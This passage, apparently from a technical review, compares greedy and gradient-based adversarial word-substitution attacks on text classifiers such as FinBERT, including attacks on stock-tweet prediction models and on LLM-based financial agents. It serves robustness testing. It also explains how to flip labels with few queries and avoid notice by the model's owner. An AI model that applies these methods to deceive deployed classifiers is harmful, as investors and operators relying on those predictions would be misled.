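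FinBERT is a transformer and fits neither description. Its layers mix information from all the words, so one replacement can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of another. Even without such mixing, the softmax makes each change's effect on the probability depend on the other changes. For example, if a victim model has two labels, the wrong label starts 4 points behind in raw score, and each of two changes gains it 2 points, its probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 to 0.50. The second change adds almost four times as much as the first.

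Greedy search often does well on transformers, as the results against BERT show, but a failed greedy attack doesn't prove that no successful change exists. Lei and colleagues also show that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

### Keeping more than one version

Beam search keeps the best few partly altered texts at each step instead of one, so it would find the pair of verbs if the version with "declined" was among those kept after the first step. Genetic search can combine changes that arose in different texts. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes crossing two altered texts by taking the word at each position from one or the other at random. Swarm search moves each text in a group towards the best version it has reached so far and the best that any member has reached. These searches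 can recover from a poor first choice, but they can take a very large number of queries. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025), Enhos, Wein and Alfeld tested attacks on film reviews. Swarm search succeeded every time but took about 104,600 queries per attack, while BERT-Attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with 787.

### Learning from earlier attacks

Queries cost so little that money seldom stops an attacker. The greater risk is that the model's owner notices one account sending hundreds of nearly identical texts.

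Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reduced the number of queries by reusing old ones. They fitted a simple statistical model to the successes and failures of earlier attacks and used it to rank the words in a new text, instead of deleting words to rank them. They also recorded which direction in the space of word vectors had lowered the victim model's confidence most, and tried only candidates in that direction. On film reviews, this cut TextFooler's average from 1,134 queries to 404, with almost the same success. Their genetic search went from 6,493 queries to 212, but that comparison is less reliable because they took the higher figure from Li and colleagues and used a population of only about five texts.

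Enhos and colleagues built two dictionaries of substitutions before the attack, one for attacking positive reviews and one for negative reviews. They ran a modified TextFooler over IMDb film reviews, recorded the substitutions that flipped labels, and scored each one by its effect on the victim model, how often it had worked, and how little it changed the meaning. During an attack, the program applies the highest-scoring entries that fit the text, tries at most 30 substitutions, and then restores any word that did not need to change.

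Against BERT, this attack succeeded on 99.70% of the reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. That average excludes the queries used to build the dictionaries and to run 2,000 earlier attacks that refined the scores. A better guide for an outsider is the version that used a dictionary built on a similar model and no earlier attacks on the victim model. It succeeded 97.73% of the time with an average of 31.22 queries.

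Enhos and colleagues' query counts are also hard to compare with older ones. They report 107 queries for TextFooler, but the deletions alone would take about 215 on the 215-word IMDb reviews that Jin and colleagues used. Enhos and colleagues probably attacked shorter passages or counted queries differently. They did not test financial text, and a dictionary with swaps such as "brilliant" to "brainy" would be of little use on earnings news, so an attacker would have to build a new one.

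### When the victim returns only a label

TextFooler's ranking fails when the attacker sees only the predicted label (hard-label access). Deleting any one of the four words in the Acme headline leaves the label unchanged, so all four would appear equally unimportant. Three attacks from 2026 address this in different ways, but their developers tested them on reviews and topic-classification texts, not on financial sentiment data.

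Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for words that keep the classifier's label from changing. Their program keeps a small group of words, masks others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. It starts with single words and enlarges the most promising group one word at a time, using more queries on groups whose effect is still uncertain. In one film review, keeping "great" alone did not preserve the label reliably enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. The program then replaces the words in the group with synonyms.

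This approach should suit the headline with two verbs. Either "plunged" or "slumped" can keep the label negative when a mask hides the other, so both would score highly even though deleting either one alone does almost nothing. However, the method still grows the group greedily, and Liang and colleagues note that beam search might find better groups but would need more queries.

PivotAttack was tested with a limit of 100 queries per text on five datasets, which contain film reviews (MR and SST-2), business reviews (Yelp), product reviews (Amazon) and questions (Yahoo). On the short MR reviews, it succeeded against BERT 47.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven rivals. On the much longer Yelp reviews, its success rate was 9.7%, no better than the best rival's. Against Qwen2.5, a small generative language model, its success rate on MR was 44.1% before the model was trained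 for the task and 32.1% after.

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that greedy search fixes each word once chosen, which rules out combinations that might have been better. LBA replaces words at random until the label flips, restores as many of the original words as it can, and then keeps revising the altered positions, even those it has already revised. It favours positions that have often contributed to flips, and texts that are fluent and close to the original. It occasionally accepts a worse text, which helps it escape local optima.

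The tests covered MR, IMDb and Yelp reviews and AG news items, with 50 to 1,000 queries per text, depending on length. With 50 queries per MR review, LBA changed an average of 14.0% of the words when attacking BERT, compared with 21.6% for the next-best hard-label attack. All the hard-label attacks had the same success rate, 90.7%, because they shared the same random start.

That rate is not comparable with PivotAttack's 47.5% because LBA has no limit on the number of changed words. Some flips may also occur because the new words change the text's meaning. Guo and colleagues showed altered MR reviews from a 100-query test to ten volunteers, who chose the original label only 70.4% of the time.

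In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run existing attacks in sequence. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. They chose a sequence of three attacks using MR reviews and BERT, then used it unchanged on SST-2, AG News, Yahoo and Yelp, with 1,000 queries per text and at most 10% of the words changed.

Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained on SST-2, the sequence succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack. Running the three strongest single attacks in a row reached only 40.1%, partly because they tend to succeed on the same texts. A pair of attacks that other researchers had combined by hand reached 41.6%, so the automatic search for a sequence added only 0.4 percentage points.

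The 10% limit allows no changes in a text of fewer than ten words, so the six-word Acme headline would count as robust without being tested.

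## How do gradient-based attacks work when words are discrete?

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the victim's loss, which gives the effect of a small change in any word vector. The standard attack on images, projected gradient descent, uses the gradient to repeatedly shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the result is still an image. This doesn't work on text because only certain vectors correspond to words. FinBERT has vectors for only about 30,000 tokens, so a small step away from the vector for "slipped" gives a vector that matches no token and can't appear in a headline.

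One early method replaced a word with a real word that lay roughly in the gradient's direction. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a version that picks positions at random and chooses the replacement whose shift from the original word best matches the signs of the gradient's entries. They rated its success as low. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) write that the first attack of this kind considerably changed the meaning of its texts.

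### Scoring a swap with the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient only to score swaps between real tokens. They designed the attack for single characters and then adapted it to words. The score is the familiar estimate of the rise in the loss when a word's vector changes from e to e′:

gain ≈ g · (e′ − e)

where g is the gradient at e. Ebrahimi and colleagues write this differently, with each word as a long list that has a 1 in that word's place and zeros elsewhere. Swapping word a for word b subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another, so the estimate is the loss's slope for b minus its slope for a. The two forms agree because the slope for any word is the dot product of g with that word's vector.

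One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give g at every position. Testing every token in FinBERT's vocabulary directly at each position of a 20-token sentence would take about 600,000 forward passes. The estimate replaces them with the same number of dot products, which take a computer about a second at most. The formula also covers deletion if e′ is the vector of the padding token.

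Take word vectors with only two numbers, and let g = (0.8, −0.3) and e = (0.2, 0.5).

| Candidate | Vector | Shift from e | Estimated gain | Distance from e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35 | 0.41 |
| B | (0.3, −0.6) | (0.1, −1.1) | 0.08 + 0.33 = 0.41 | 1.10 |

B has the higher estimate, but it is much further from e. The estimate extends the slope at e in a straight line, and Lei and colleagues point out that its error can grow with the square of the distance. That square is about seven times as large for B as for A. If the loss curves downward with a second derivative of −0.5 in every direction, the true gains are about 0.31 for A and 0.1 for B, so the attacker has picked B when A would have been better.

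Lei and colleagues give two reasons to expect such errors. Synonyms can lie far apart, and many networks contain activation functions whose slope changes abruptly. The distance between synonyms is the main concern for FinBERT, because its activation function is smooth. A sensible attacker would run the model on the few candidates with the best estimates before choosing one.

### Several changes at once

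If the estimate were exact, the gain from changing several words would be the sum of the gains from changing each one. The attacker could then find the best candidate at each position and keep the highest-scoring positions. Lei and colleagues prove that this simplified problem, unlike the real one, can be solved in polynomial time. However, it ignores interactions between words. In the headline "Profit plunged and sales slumped after strike", softening either verb does little while the other remains, so gradients taken at the original text would probably undervalue both changes.

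HotFlip reduces this problem by computing a new gradient after each change. It also uses beam search. If it keeps ten versions of the text at each step and can make up to three changes, it needs about 30 forward and 30 backward passes.

Lei and colleagues instead combine the gradient with greedy search. Their program selects several words whose vectors have the largest gradients, then looks for the best combination of replacements. It can soften both verbs in a single round if it selects both.

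Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking BERT*, use another hybrid attack against a BERT model trained on tweet sentiment. They keep TextFooler's general procedure but rank the words by their gradients, so they don't have to query the model again with each word deleted. Their program then tries replacements in turn until the prediction changes or the model's confidence drops.

These methods all fail if the candidate sets contain no damaging word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film-review sentences, they allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace stop words. With one or two changes per sentence, they obtained only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly, which they attribute to the strict constraints.

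### Mixing words with adjustable weights

Continuous relaxation lets the search pass through the space between words and return to real words at the end. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, give each candidate k a score s_k, which can be any number, and turn the scores into weights:

w_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The weights w_k again come from a softmax, and the victim classifier receives the mixed vector v = Σ_k w_k e_k in place of a single word's vector. In the example above, weights of 0.2 on the original word, 0.5 on A and 0.3 on B give the mixture (0.43, 0.12), which is not the vector of any word.

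The attacker can now raise the loss in small steps, because the weights can change gradually. The slope of the loss with respect to the score s_k is

w_k × g · (e_k − v)

where g is the gradient at the mixture. This contains the same dot product as HotFlip's estimate, measured from the mixture instead of the original word. A candidate gains weight when moving towards it would raise the loss. The attacker recomputes g after every step, so the search can follow the curve of the loss where HotFlip makes one long extrapolation.

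The possible mixtures form the convex hull of the candidates' vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Dong and colleagues prefer the hull to two older choices, a ball around the original word and a box large enough to hold every candidate. The ball can miss some candidates, and the box includes a great deal of space that no mixture can reach.

### Choosing positions within the budget

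The attacker also needs to choose which words to change. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that Xie and colleagues later applied to tweets. The original attack targeted a model that processed computer code, and the permitted changes included renaming variables and inserting lines that do nothing.

They replace each yes-or-no selection variable z_j with a number between 0 and 1, and require the numbers to add up to no more than the budget. At each step, the program moves the variables along the gradient and then projects them, which means finding the closest set of values that obeys the limits. ("Descent" in the method's name refers to lowering an attack loss, such as the negative of the victim's loss.)

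Suppose the budget is one word and a step takes the variables for four words to 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. Raising the negative value to 0 leaves a total of 1.7, which is over the budget. The program therefore subtracts the same amount from every variable and again sets negative values to 0. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The program finds the right amount by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

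*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of projection for text and gives the correct formulas. Srikant and colleagues' appendix swaps the formula for positions with the one for replacements, so implementations should follow *TextGrad*.

### Getting back to real words

A mixture is useless to someone who has to publish a sentence. Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a sparsity penalty from the loss, based on the entropy of the weights:

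H = −Σ_k w_k log w_k

Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the weight. It is 1.03 for weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but 0.39 for 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Penalizing entropy pushes the search towards mixtures dominated by one word, but the search may still end on a mixture. The simplest final step is to round by keeping the positions and candidates with the largest weights.

Sampling is an alternative to rounding. Hou and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities. At each step, their program draws 20 real texts, computes a gradient for each and averages the results, so the gradients reflect how the victim responds to real tokens. Without sampling, the attack success rate fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. After 20 steps, the program draws another 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that misleads the victim. If none does, it starts again from different weights, up to ten times.

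They also replace the cross-entropy loss with the gap between the original label's raw score and the highest raw score of any other label. They set this loss to 0 once another label's score reaches the original label's. After that, only a separate fluency term affects the search, so it stops making the text stranger just to increase the victim model's error.

The Gumbel-softmax builds randomness into the mixture itself. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use it in an attack called GBDA. The weights become

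w_k = exp((s_k + n_k) / T) / Σ_j exp((s_j + n_j) / T)

where n_k is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and T is the temperature. If the noisy scores of three words are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word already has 99% of the weight. Low temperatures thus produce something close to a random choice of one word, but with weights that still have gradients.

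GBDA learns a score for every word in the vocabulary at each position, about 600,000 numbers for a 20-token sentence. It has no fixed limit on the number of changes and instead penalises text that is awkward or dissimilar to the original. This is risky for financial news, because only the similarity penalty discourages replacing "rose" with "fell". Even after successful optimisation, the victim model classifies some sampled texts correctly, so the program keeps sampling until the model misclassifies one or the program reaches a limit.

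Yang and colleagues use the same random weights to train a separate network that proposes changes to new texts. Training takes time, but the network can then attack a large collection of texts with few further runs of the victim classifier.

### Joint optimisation

Xie and colleagues had to choose tweets and words as well as replacements. Softmax weights suit only the choice of replacement, where the candidates can share a vector because only one of them will fill the position. The words of a tweet all have to remain, and a weighted sum would combine them into a single vector. "Shares drop after results" would become what Xie and colleagues call "one hypothetical word" instead of a sequence of four. A weighted sum over tweets would merge a whole day's messages in the same way.

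Their joint optimisation solver (JO) therefore uses softmax weights only for the replacements. For tweets and positions, it uses separate variables between 0 and 1, which work like dials. If m_i is the variable for tweet i and z_ij the one for its word j, the altered copy has this vector at position j:

(1 − m_i z_ij) × original word + m_i z_ij × mixture of candidates

With m_i = 0.5 and z_ij = 0.6, the position is 70% original and 30% mixture, and every other word keeps its own place. The solver then works as follows:

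1. It adds a copy of every tweet from the current day to the input, so that each tweet variable can receive a gradient.
2. It blends the words in the copies according to the current variables and runs the victim model.
3. It computes the loss, including the sparsity penalty, and the gradients for all three sets of variables.
4. It updates the replacement scores directly. It updates the tweet and position variables too, and projects them back within their budgets.
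5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the loss settled after about four rounds.
6. It keeps the tweets with the largest values of m, up to the tweet budget. Within them, the positions and replacements with the largest values determine the altered text.

Step 1 makes the optimisation differ from the real attack. On a day with ten tweets, the victim model processes 20 during the optimisation, the ten originals plus ten copies. An attacker with a one-tweet budget posts only one copy, so the model then processes 11. A wording that works alongside nine other copies may fail when it is the only copy posted.

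Because JO multiplies the variables, the gradient for z_ij contains the factor m_i. Once a tweet's variable m_i reaches 0, its position variables z_ij stop changing. If those are all 0 as well, the tweet cannot return to the search. JO can therefore settle on a poor combination, depending on the starting values.

Srikant and colleagues reported that optimising positions and replacements jointly got stuck in poor solutions on computer code. Updating them in turn took about three rounds, against nearly ten for the joint method, although each round required twice as much computation. They also smoothed the loss by averaging it over slightly randomised versions of the variables, which improved their attack. Xie and colleagues tried similar smoothing with ten noisy evaluations and found no benefit. Removing the sparsity penalty didn't change their conclusions either.

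### Alternating greedy optimisation

Xie and colleagues' other solver, alternating greedy optimisation (AGO), chooses tweets and words by their effect on the victim's loss and uses relaxation only for the replacement:

1. It tries adding altered copies of different tweets and selects the tweet that raises the loss most.
2. It searches the selected tweet for the word whose change raises the loss most, using a measure of word importance like those in greedy attacks.
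3. It optimises the softmax weights of that word's candidates by gradient and takes the candidate with the largest weight.
4. It returns to the earlier choices with the new replacement in place, and repeats.

AGO is thus a hybrid whose greedy part adds new tweets one at a time, as a real attacker would, which avoids JO's surplus copies. However, it needs more runs of the victim model. With ten tweets of 15 words each, a simple version needs ten runs to compare the tweets and another 15 to compare the words in the chosen tweet, before it optimises any replacement. JO obtains gradients for all of these choices from one forward and one backward pass.

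Deletion attacks have no replacement to optimise, so AGO becomes an ordinary greedy search. In substitution attacks, neither solver had the higher success rate against all three victim models.

### Why the relaxed optimum proves little about the rounded text

Let D be the set of allowed discrete choices and C the larger set that also includes fractional ones. Every member of D is a member of C whose variables all happen to be 0 or 1. Therefore

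largest loss in D ≤ largest loss in C

The relaxed optimum is at least as good for the attacker as the best real text. It can easily be better, but then it is not real text, so the attacker cannot publish it.

For example, suppose a model with two labels changes its prediction when the loss passes 0.69. Three candidate words give losses of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.65, so none of them succeeds. A mixture of 45% of the first and 55% of the second might still give a loss of 0.90, but rounding selects the second, which has the lowest loss of the three. The inequality still holds, but it sets no lower limit on the loss after rounding, so an attacker has to run the victim model on the finished text to learn whether the attack worked.

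The inequality is more useful to a defender. If the largest relaxed loss is below 0.69, no allowed substitution can change the prediction. But the defender would have to prove that the loss they found is the largest, because gradient methods can stop at a local peak. This can happen even though the set of mixtures is convex, since the victim's loss can have many peaks within it.

In JO, setting m_i to 0 leaves an unaltered copy of tweet i in the input, whereas the real attack posts no copy of that tweet. The inequality therefore covers attacks on the enlarged input, but not the attack that someone could carry out on Twitter.

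### Without the victim's gradients

*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for text optimisation, lists what each method needs from a model. HotFlip and newer descendants such as GCG, an attack on generative language models, need a model that accepts tokens and gives access to gradients. Relaxation methods need a differentiable loss and a model that accepts mixed vectors instead of words. Both FinBERTs allow all of this, but a service that returns only labels or probabilities does not. Ni and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical for this reason, though the objection doesn't apply to a firm testing its own classifier.

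An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can compute gradients on a substitute model. Subedi and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues, who sent artificial inputs to a remote classifier, trained a local model on the labels it returned, and altered inputs to fool the local model. The altered inputs also misled systems hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google between 84% and 96% of the time. Those systems classified images of handwritten digits, so the figures are a poor guide to financial text. Hou and colleagues found that attacks on text classifiers succeeded much less often when they moved altered texts from one model to another.

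GBDA can partly make up for that drop. After learning its scores on a substitute model, it can draw many different texts and try them on the target until one works, which requires only hard-label access. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes training a second model on the changes HotFlip chooses when attacking an accessible model. The second model then proposes changes without computing any of the target's gradients.

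With score-based access, an attacker can also estimate gradients from queries. With images, the attacker can change pixels slightly and record how the output changes, but words can't be changed by small amounts. The attacker can instead assign each candidate word a probability, sample complete texts from those probabilities and query the victim with them. The attacker then raises the probabilities of words that appear in the more damaging texts, which follows an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is noisy because each query reflects all the changes in a text at once, and reducing the noise takes more queries.

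## Which search succeeds more often, gradient-based or greedy?

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison on financial text, testing their gradient-based solver, JO, and their partly greedy solver, AGO, on the same stock-prediction models.

### Results on stock tweets

The StockNet dataset covers 88 stocks. Xie and colleagues kept 1,408 instances for testing, each pairing one stock with one day, and attacked those that the victim model had predicted correctly. Each attack added a copy of one tweet with one word changed. They also ran a random attack as a baseline.

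| Victim | Change | Random | JO | AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | substitution | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | substitution | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | substitution | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| StockNet | deletion | 3.6% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| FinGRU | deletion | 4.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| FinLSTM | deletion | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

With substitution, JO succeeded more often than AGO on StockNet and FinGRU but less often on FinLSTM. Averaged over the three models, JO succeeded 16.6% of the time, AGO 15.2% and the random attack 7.2%.

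Xie and colleagues give no margins of error, so the margins here are the present author's estimate. If a victim model predicted about 60% of the 1,408 instances correctly, each solver attacked about 845. For two success rates near 15%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 845) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. A difference should be about twice that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. JO's lead of 5.0 points on StockNet passes this test, but the gaps of 2.3 points on FinGRU and 3.2 on FinLSTM do not. The estimate is rough because it treats the results as independent. Both solvers attacked the same instances, which probably makes the true error smaller, but instances from the same day or the same share resemble each other, which makes it larger.

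The deletion results compare gradient-based and greedy search more cleanly, because AGO is purely greedy there. The solvers differ by 1.1, 0.4 and 0.5 points, all less than one standard error, so they are tied, although JO needs less computation.

On FinLSTM, both solvers' deletion attacks had success rates within 0.3 percentage points of random deletion's, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random deletion and random substitution both succeeded 11.9% of the time, so FinLSTM may be reacting more to the extra tweet than to the changed word. Adding an unaltered copy of a tweet would test this, but the published results don't include this control.

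Switching from substitution to deletion lowered JO's average success rate by 5.1 points and AGO's by 4.1. This is unsurprising, since a deletion attack has only one option for each word, while a substitution attack has a set of candidates. Some of substitution's additional successes may also come from replacements that changed the meaning, such as "unsettled" for "Buy".

Xie and colleagues compared the words their solvers targeted with those the random attack chose, using a program that sorts vocabulary into psychological and grammatical categories. The solvers' words were closer to financial writing.

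### Why a larger budget helped so little

When Xie and colleagues let JO change more tweets and more words, its success rate against StockNet rose only slightly and then levelled off. They concluded that changing one word in one tweet was most efficient. The success rate also stayed flat or even fell after about four rounds of optimisation.

Attacks on general text give very different results. Hou and colleagues varied the budget in attacks on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. Their greedy baseline used the same candidates as their gradient-based attack, TextGrad.

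| Attack | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 9.3% | 27.5% | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| TextFooler | 14.6% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| Greedy, TextGrad's candidates | 18.0% | 49.2% | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 88.7% | 95.8% |

In a 20-word sentence, these budgets allow one, two, four and six changes. After six changes, little of the original evidence for the label may be left. A concatenation attack on tweets keeps all the original evidence and the past prices in the input, however many words the attacker changes in the copies. This probably explains why the success rate levelled off so early.

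The stronger results of the manipulation attack, which removes the original tweet, support this explanation. Xie and colleagues say its success rate is similar to those of leading attacks on general text. Their main attack therefore seems to be limited mostly because the attacker can't remove the original tweet, and a better search would not change that.

### What gradients add on general text

These studies used older classifiers, but some controlled the comparison better than the financial studies did. In Hou and colleagues' tests, TextGrad beat greedy search at every budget, and its lead was largest, at 13.5 points, when the budget was smallest. An attacker that can change only one word in a sentence can't make up for a poor choice later. On AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, TextGrad succeeded against BERT 74.5% of the time and greedy search 60.4%, with a budget of 25%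 of the words.

TextGrad also used more computation, averaging 3.65 seconds per film-review sentence compared with 1.03 for TextFooler. It could restart up to ten times, so some of its lead may come from having more attempts. In Hou and colleagues' results table, a score-based attack called BBA succeeded 74.7% of the time against BERT on AG News, slightly more often than the full version of TextGrad. This contradicts their statement that five optimisation steps were enough to beat the best score-based attack on every dataset.

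HotFlip also uses gradients, but it did worse than greedy search at every budget. This is probably because it relies on linear estimates, while TextGrad repeatedly tests actual sampled texts.

Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 when they attacked a convolutional network by changing at most 20% of the words. All three searches they tested chose from the same candidates.

| Texts | Gradient estimate alone | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy |
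|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails (spam or not) | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Business reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The hybrid in the last column changes up to five words at a time, and Lei and colleagues report that it takes a fifth to a third as long as greedy search. However, their test put greedy search at a disadvantage because they left dropout on during the attack, so the network randomly ignored 5% of its units on each run. This noise could hide the effect of one replacement more easily than the effect of five. The hybrid's lead would probably be smaller against classifiers in normal use, which have dropout switched off.

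In Yang and colleagues' 2018 comparison, greedy search succeeded more often than their Gumbel attack, which trains a separate network to propose changes. With two words changed in each film review, the greedy attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 75 percentage points and the Gumbel attack lowered it by 25. The greedy attack ran the victim model about 1,300 times for an average review, while the Gumbel attack was the fastest method tested, even including its training time. The Gumbel attack's altered texts also succeeded as often against other models, whereas the greedy attack's altered film reviews were less effective against them.

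Both attacks chose replacements from the 500 most common words in the dataset and did not require them to be synonyms. In one altered review, an allusion described as "less than subtle" became "less than worst". The comparison between the two searches still holds, but the success rates are weak evidence of how often attacks that have to preserve meaning would succeed.

### When the choice of search hardly matters

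Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared searches while keeping the candidates and filters fixed. In one test, every attack replaced words greedily, and the attacks differed only in the order in which they tried the words. On 500 film reviews, with tightly filtered candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, ordering words by the size of their gradients succeeded against BERT 19.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% for ordering them by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. By my estimate, that gap is only about one standard error.

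Yoo and colleagues found that rankings based on deleting or masking words did as well as or better than gradient ranking in 12 of 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source. The clearest benefit of gradient ranking was that it needed fewer queries. On the film reviews, it needed an average of 14 queries per successful attack, compared with 29 for deletion ranking.

The source of candidate words affected success far more than the search method did. A greedy search that compared all positions at every step succeeded on 20.6% of the film reviews with the counter-fitted candidates and on 78.6% with candidates from HowNet, which had no threshold for word similarity. Replacing greedy search with swarm search while keeping the counter-fitted candidates raised success only to 21.8% and increased the average number of queries from 35 to 2,413.

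*Don't Search for a Search Method* explains why the searches had such similar success rates under the strict filters. At a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the average word in the counter-fitted vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours, so most searches test nearly the same few texts. On the film reviews, the paper reports success rates of 17.3% for repeated random choices, 20.4% for a search that estimates gradients from queries, and 20.6% for greedy search.

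Without the filters, the random method succeeded 98.7% of the time and greedy search 100%, but the random method changed 37.5% of the words and greedy search only 9.2%. With loose filters and no budget, almost any search can flip the label, and a better search mainly reduces the number of words changed.

### The 92.5% result on FinBERT

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a much larger gap. Its white-box attack uses gradients to find extra text that misleads the model, and a language model then rewrites that text as ordinary prose. On FinBERT and Financial PhraseBank, the success rates were 92.5% for this attack and 7.0% for TextFooler.

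TextFooler has to replace existing words with close substitutes, while the attack by Liu and colleagues appends new text, so comparing their success rates doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. The appended text can also add information that might reasonably lead a reader to choose a different label. Liu and colleagues divide successes by all the texts in the dataset, whereas the usual success rate divides them only by the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

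The abstract gives the attack's success rate as 93.4%, which is the highest result in the paper's main table and comes from FinBERT on the positive class of Twitter Financial News Sentiment. The choice of figure makes little difference, because the rate on FinBERT ranged from 91.3% to 93.4% across all classes of the three datasets.

Their tests of altered versions of the attack are more informative about search. All the versions in this table append text to PhraseBank sentences and target FinBERT.

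| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 92.5% |
| Without the rewriting step | 93.1% |
| Simple rounding to the highest-weighted tokens | 72.8% |
| Random search instead of gradients | 12.3% |

The attack did 80 points worse when random search replaced the gradient-based search. This is strong evidence that gradients help when an attacker can choose from a whole vocabulary, where very few random choices are likely to work. The difference between the full attack and simple rounding also shows how much less effective an attack can become when its mixtures are converted back to real tokens. But Liu and colleagues don't say how many texts the random search tried, and they didn't test a greedy search that could append text in the same way.

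The closest thing to such a test is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to shortlist tokens, runs the model on a sample of the resulting texts, and keeps the best. On PhraseBank, GCG succeeded between 73% and 75% of the time, depending on the class. AutoPrompt, an older method that also uses gradients to choose tokens, succeeded only about 17% of the time. Gradients alone therefore don't guarantee a high success rate.

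Liu and colleagues obtained similar results on FinGPT, with success rates of 89% to 91% on PhraseBank. They also attacked three types of financial agent, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The attack reduced the accuracy of FinRobot, an agent running on Qwen3-8B, from 89% to 36%. For agents, they define "attack success rate" as this drop in accuracy, which was 53 points for FinRobot.

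### Why TextFooler reached only 7%

TextFooler's 7% success rate on FinBERT is far below its results elsewhere. Against BERT on film reviews, Jin and colleagues' own tests imply a success rate of about 87%, and Hou and colleagues measured 83% when the attack could change up to 25% of the words.

In the same tests by Liu and colleagues, TextFooler's success rate against ordinary BERT was 9% to 12%, almost as low as against FinBERT, so FinBERT's financial training doesn't seem to be the main reason TextFooler did badly. Financial sentences don't seem to be the main reason either. Roth and colleagues attacked a different model on short PhraseBank sentences and succeeded 50.9% of the time with counter-fitted candidates, the type that TextFooler uses.

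The settings are a more likely cause. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, stricter filters alone cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. In Hou and colleagues' tests, allowing changes to only 5% of the words cut it to 14.6%. Strict filters and a low word limit together could plausibly bring it down to 7%, especially in sentences where names, figures and stop words leave few words to change. Liu and colleagues do not give TextFooler's filters or word limit in the main text of their paper, so this explanation is a guess. A fault in how they ran TextFooler would also fit the figures.

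### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair comparison gives both searches the same victim model, texts, candidates and constraints. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler, a greedy attack, succeeded on 99.7% of film reviews, against 97.0% for an earlier genetic attack, but the two attacks used different filters. When *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* compared the two searches under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often.

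A fair comparison also needs the same budget for both attacks, ideally tested at more than one level. In Hou and colleagues' results, raising TextFooler's budget from 10% to 20% of the words increased its success rate by 33 percentage points, more than twice its gap to TextGrad at 10%. Giving the two attacks different budgets could easily make the weaker search look better.

Access to the victim model is harder to equalise. A tester with white-box access can run both searches and measure how much the gradients raise the success rate. A tester who can't compute the victim's gradients has to compare greedy search with a search that uses gradients from a substitute model.

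Running time on the same machine is a better way to equalise computation than the number of queries, because a gradient requires a backward pass through the model, which typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass that answers a query. If the gradient-based attack may restart ten times, the greedy attack should be allowed the same total running time, which could be used for beam search or different starting choices.

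For short financial sentences, a tester can also find out how much a better search could raise the success rate by trying every allowed change. A sentence with three changeable words and ten candidates for each has only 11³ − 1 = 1,330 altered versions. Running them all through a local copy of FinBERT takes little compute and shows whether any of them flips the label. If none does, no search could have succeeded, so the failure is not evidence against the search method.

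*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* provides a mathematical benchmark for cases where there are too many versions of a text to try them all. For very small changes, it derives a formula for the largest possible shift inside the victim model relative to the change in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. It then tests how well a search through a finite list approximates that worst case, using FinBERT and PhraseBank.

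None of these studies compares gradient-based and greedy word substitution on FinBERT with the same candidates and budget. PhraseBank is large enough for such a test, because FinBERT correctly labels about 2,200 of the sentences on which all annotators agreed. With that many attacks per search, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be at most about 1.5 percentage points by my estimate, so a gap of more than three points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

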